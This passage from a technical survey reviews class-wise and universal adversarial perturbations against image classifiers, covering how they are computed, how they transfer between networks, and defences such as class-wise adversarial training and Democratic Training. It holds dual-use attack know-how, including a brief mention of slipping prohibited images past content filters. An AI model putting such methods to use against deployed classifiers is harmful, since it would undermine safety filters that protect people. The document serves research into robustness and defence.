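The paper's photographs make the patches look more selective than the leakage rates do. They show each patch changing the prediction for an object of the source class but not for an object of another class. But at these rates, more than half of the images from other classes stay out of the sink class, so it is easy to find an object that the patch doesn't move there. If Benz and colleagues had picked an object from another class at random for each of the three patches, and the rates for ImageNet images applied to real scenes, all three objects would have stayed out of the sink class about 18% of the time. The photographs show that the patch can work as intended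 on a real object, but the leakage rates are much better evidence of how selective it is.

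## Perturbations computed for one class without sparing the others

Unlike CD-UAP, a class-wise attack aims at one class without trying to protect the others. Gupta and colleagues use a formula to compute such a perturbation in seconds without any photographs, not even the held-out ones that Fast Feature Fool uses in its stopping criterion.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose that a linear classifier gives class i the score uᵢ·x + bᵢ, where uᵢ contains one weight for each pixel value. To move an image from class j to class i, a perturbation v has to close the gap between the two scores. It closes the gap by (uᵢ − uⱼ)·v, which is largest within the budget when

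v = ε sign(uᵢ − uⱼ)

This is the perturbation from the two-class linear example, with the difference between two classes' weights in place of w. The best choice of i is the class whose boundary is nearest, and that depends on the image. Since a class-wise pattern can't depend on the image, Gupta and colleagues replace uᵢ with the average weights of all the classes other than j. With K classes, the perturbation for class j is

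vⱼ = ε sign( Σᵢ≠ⱼ uᵢ / (K − 1) − uⱼ )

In a linear classifier, this lowers the score of class j as far as possible relative to the average score of the other classes.

A deep network has no single set of weights linking pixels to classes, so the method builds a linear copy of the network. The copy keeps the trained weights but omits non-linear steps such as ReLU, and it averages neighbouring values wherever the original keeps only the largest. The copy's layers are together equivalent to one matrix, whose rows serve as the uᵢ. Multiplying the layers out would take a lot of computation. Because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere, Gupta and colleagues instead obtain the rows by feeding the copy one random input and computing the gradient of each class's score. They then use the resulting patterns against the original network.

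### How much of the network is linear?

Gupta and colleagues measured how each approximation affects the attack's success rate. They started with an attack that treats the real network as linear around each image and aims for the nearest class. They then switched to the average class, and finally to the linear copy. Only the last version gives one fixed pattern per class. The table shows the success rates in per cent.

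| Dataset | Budget | Nearest class | Average class | Average class, linear copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 76.5 | 97.5 | 81.5 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 97.5 | 83.9 | 51.8 |
| ImageNet (VGG-16) | 10 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 46.0 |

On VGG-16, aiming for the average class lowers the share of predictions changed by only 3 points, but using the linear copy lowers it by another 50. If the network were nearly linear, its gradients would be close to those of the copy, and using the copy would make little difference. The pattern still changes far more predictions than random noise, which changes 8% to 10%, so the copy captures something useful about the network.

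Gupta and colleagues tested linearity more directly on their MNIST network, which has only two convolutional layers. They took an image of one digit and an altered version that the network classified as another digit, and found the point between them where the two digits' scores were equal. They fitted a flat surface to many such points for each pair of digits. The fit reached their threshold, an R² of at least 0.9 (1 is perfect), for 38 of 81 boundaries. Ten digits form 45 pairs, or 90 if the order matters, and they don't explain why they count 81. They conclude that the boundaries are "largely linear", although fewer than half met their threshold. They don't report this test for any ImageNet network.

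Shared directions may explain the method's success better than flat boundaries. On MNIST, perturbations computed for individual images lay mostly in a few directions, and the class-wise patterns lined up closely with those directions. Random patterns drawn from the five leading directions fooled the network on 36% of images on average. After adversarial training, the average fooling rate fell to 1.7%, and no boundary had an R² of 0.9 or more.

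### Results on ImageNet

The next table gives fooling ratios in per cent at a budget of 10, averaged over all classes. Each image receives the pattern for its own class.

| Computed on | VGG-F | CaffeNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 51.7 | 36.5 | 22.4 | 15.6 | 25.2 |
| CaffeNet | 40.6 | 47.3 | 36.8 | 25.8 | 39.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 49.4 | 41.3 | 43.6 | 33.3 | 46.9 |
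| ResNet-50 | 46.3 | 40.8 | 41.1 | 33.8 | 48.1 |
| VGG-16 | 44.7 | 42.7 | 36.1 | 23.6 | 46.0 |

Gupta and colleagues compare their method with Fast Feature Fool only on speed, and theirs is orders of magnitude faster. At the same budget, Fast Feature Fool is a much stronger attack on VGG-F and CaffeNet and about equally strong on VGG-16, although it uses a single pattern for all classes.

Patterns computed on the ResNets lose little of their effect when they transfer to other networks. Those from ResNet-50 even fool VGG-16 slightly more often than patterns computed on VGG-16 itself do. Removing the non-linear steps may discard much of what is specific to one network, which would weaken the attack on that network but help it transfer to others.

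The fooling ratio varied widely between classes. On VGG-16, it was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37. With 50 validation images per class, chance would typically shift a class's ratio by only about 7 points, which is too little to explain this spread. A class's ratios on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 differed by only 11 points on average. Gupta and colleagues conclude that some ImageNet classes are inherently harder to attack, but they don't identify the cause.

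Under the linear model, a class may be resistant because the network recognises it by a wide margin, or because its weights differ so little from the average that the pattern barely lowers its relative score. Neither cause has to be a property of the class itself, because both networks learned from the same photographs.

### What happens to the other classes

Even in a linear classifier, the formula can cause errors on classes it isn't aimed at. In an invented example with two pixels and a budget of 1, the weights are (2, −1) for "bus", (1, 0) for "cup" and (−2, 2) for "pear". The formula gives the pattern (−1, 1) for buses, which lowers the "bus" score by 3 but also lowers "cup" by 1 and raises "pear" by 4. A picture of a cup whose "cup" score was 4 above its "pear" score is now classified as a pear.

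Gupta and colleagues didn't measure this kind of damage. All their fooling ratios are for images that received the pattern for their own class. They suggest adding one class's pattern to every image to stop the network from ever predicting that class, but don't test how that would affect the other predictions. The survey by Zhang and colleagues therefore had no experimental basis for listing the method as class-discriminative.

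Other evidence suggests that the damage can be large. The CIFAR-100 pattern that Zhang and colleagues trained without a sparing loss harmed the other classes nearly as much as the attacked ones. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, by Benz and three co-authors, reports a similar effect for class-wise perturbations but gives no figures.

Benz and his co-authors add that class-wise perturbations can't serve as an attack in practice, because the attacker doesn't know a new image's class and so can't choose the matching pattern. This holds when the pattern is fixed in front of a camera, but not when the attacker selects the images and therefore knows what they show. Gupta and colleagues give the example of someone trying to get a prohibited picture past a content filter.

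People who want to avoid being identified by face-recognition systems also know the class, which is their own identity. *OPOM* (2022) computes one pattern, or "mask", for each person, which that person can add to any new photograph of themselves. Making a new mask for every photograph protected people better but took 1.65 to 3.5 seconds per image on a graphics processor, and up to 41 seconds without one. *AdvCloak* (2023) reports average protection success rates of about 89% for masks made for single photographs, 73% for one type of personal mask, and 28% for a mask shared by everyone. Damage to other classes hardly matters, since nobody needs to add the mask to other people's photographs.

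### Training a network against one perturbation per class

A defender training a network knows each image's class and can always choose the perturbation computed for that class. Benz and colleagues use class-wise perturbations this way to make networks more robust.

According to the survey, earlier defences either retrained the network on perturbations computed in advance, which helped only slightly, or computed new ones throughout training, which took about 20 times as long as normal training. Universal adversarial training, by Shafahi and co-authors, avoids both problems by updating the perturbation and the network together. It uses the gradients from each batch to adjust the network's weights to lower the loss and the perturbation to raise it, so the perturbation adapts as the network changes.

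Shafahi and co-authors used one perturbation for all classes, but Benz and colleagues found that such a perturbation affects classes unequally. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy for every class except "bird", perhaps because it caused the network to classify other images as birds. Training a network against this perturbation therefore exposes it to few effective attacks on bird images. Perturbations computed separately for each class reduced accuracy to about 10% or less on all ten classes.

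Their method therefore keeps one perturbation per class. In each batch, it adds the "cat" perturbation to the cat images, the "ship" perturbation to the ship images, and so on, then updates the network and all the perturbations. The table gives accuracy on clean images and then accuracy under a universal perturbation with a budget of 8. "Image-specific" training uses a new adversarial example for each image. ImageNet-10 contains ten randomly selected ImageNet classes.

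| Dataset and network | No defence | Image-specific | One perturbation | One per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.9 / 20.9 | 83.8 / 82.6 | 93.7 / 88.5 | 93.6 / 93.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 96.2 / 20.2 | 86.8 / 86.1 | 94.4 / 89.8 | 94.9 / 94.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 76.5 / 6.6 | 56.2 / 54.7 | 69.7 / 66.8 | 70.3 / 68.2 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | 81.9 / 5.4 | 60.5 / 59.8 | 76.0 / 71.8 | 77.1 / 74.0 |
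| ImageNet-10, ResNet-18 | 92.8 / 49.0 | – | 89.8 / 80.2 | 89.2 / 85.0 |
| ImageNet-10, Wide-ResNet | 97.6 / 49.6 | – | 89.0 / 81.3 | 91.0 / 90.4 |

Using one perturbation per class raised accuracy under attack in every case. The gain of 5 points for the Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 is probably overstated, because Benz and colleagues had to reimplement the older method. The inventors of that method reported up to 91.8% accuracy under attack, which reduces the gain to 3 points.

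The gain was only 1 to 2 points on CIFAR-100. With 100 classes, a batch of 128 would contain about one image per class, so each update to a perturbation would use very little data. This could be a bigger problem with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which the paper doesn't test.

Robustness also became more even across classes. With a single training perturbation, the CIFAR-10 network remained relatively weak on birds, cats, deer and dogs. Class-wise training improved all four considerably, although they were still the weakest classes. The paper shows this only in a chart. It also doesn't report accuracy against class-wise perturbations or ones computed for each image. Its claim that one network is "almost immune" therefore applies only to ordinary universal attacks.

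### Repairing a network without computing universal perturbations

Class-wise training needs the full training set and a perturbation for every class. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) describes a way to repair a trained network without either. Universal perturbations cause a few strong features to dominate the network's deep layers, and the method relies on this side effect.

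They measure this by converting a layer's activations into proportions p_k that sum to 1 and computing the entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k. Four equally active neurons have an entropy of 1.39. If one neuron has 97% of the total and the others have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. Adding a universal perturbation to a photograph lowered the entropy in deep layers towards the value for the perturbation alone. This fits Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that a universal perturbation dominates the photograph.

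Democratic Training alters each clean image, within the budget, to lower the entropy of a late layer. It then fine-tunes the network to classify both the altered and clean versions correctly, so the network learns not to depend on a few dominant features. The defender doesn't need to know which sink class an attacker might choose, but does need labelled images, up to 5% as many as the training set contains, or about 60,000 for ImageNet.

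Sun and colleagues tested seven networks on five datasets, with eight sink-class perturbations for each network. The repair took 19 minutes on average. It lowered the share of images classified as the sink class from 79.4% to 2.8% and raised accuracy on perturbed images from 12.6% to 69.3%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 points. Two other defences, TRADES and DensePure, kept accuracy on perturbed images above 80% but lowered clean accuracy by 11 and 12 points. Sun and colleagues don't compare their method with class-wise training.

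The 2.8% figure applies to perturbations computed before the repair. An attacker with access to the repaired network can compute new ones, which moved an average of 23.6% of images into the sink class across six networks (range 5.8% to 40.9%). The 23.6% figure is the better measure of the defence because Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker has the network's weights.

Perturbations meant to cause any wrong answer were also harder to stop. The repair lowered their average fooling ratio from 90.7% to 30.0%, but the ratio on VGG-19 was still 55.9%. Sun and colleagues suggest that these perturbations affect entropy differently, and found no clear separation between the entropies of clean and perturbed images on VGG-19.

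### One tissue image, one tissue class or all images

*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, a preprint from October 2025, compares perturbations computed for one image, one class and all images. The targets are foundation models, which are large networks that are pre-trained on tissue images and that other researchers use to extract features. The main target, UNI2-h, is a vision transformer. A small classifier uses its features to sort images of colorectal tissue into nine classes, such as fat, muscle and tumour. At a budget of 20, random noise had almost no effect. Accuracy on clean images was 97.4%, and the table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent.

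| Perturbation computed for | Images used to compute it | New images |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| One tissue class | 1.4 | 29.8 |
| All images | 14.1 | 12.3 |

The new images in the second row belong to the attacked class. The class-wise pattern did worse on them than the universal one, even though it had to disrupt only one kind of tissue. The preprint attributes this to overfitting, which it says decreases as a perturbation becomes more universal.

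However, the attacks also use different losses. The first two maximise the classifier's cross-entropy, while the universal attack pushes UNI2-h's features for the perturbed image away from those for the clean one. The universal attack also randomly masks parts of the input during training, which reduces overfitting to one model. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the number of classes covered.

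The preprint says the class-wise pattern has "little effect" on other tissue types but gives no number for this in its text. If that is right, it would be an exception to what Benz and colleagues report for ordinary photographs. The loss has no term that spares other tissue, so the selectivity would have to come from the images or the model.

The transfer results cover only the universal pattern. The pattern computed on UNI2-h lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 48.7% on Prov-Gigapath and from 97.2% to 25.5% on Virchow2, which are also vision transformers. The journal version, *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), adds two convolutional networks. On a separate tissue collection, the same pattern lowered their accuracy from 92.8% to 46.9% and from 83.1% to 20.0%. These results are some of the clearest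 evidence that a universal perturbation can transfer from a transformer to convolutional networks, although the perturbation budget is twice the usual one.

The universal pattern was less effective on smooth muscle than on other tissue. Wang and colleagues suggest that muscle has a uniform, coarse texture that fine noise can't fully disrupt. But the ImageNet images that best resisted universal perturbations tended to have fine, repetitive detail, so this explanation may not apply beyond tissue images.
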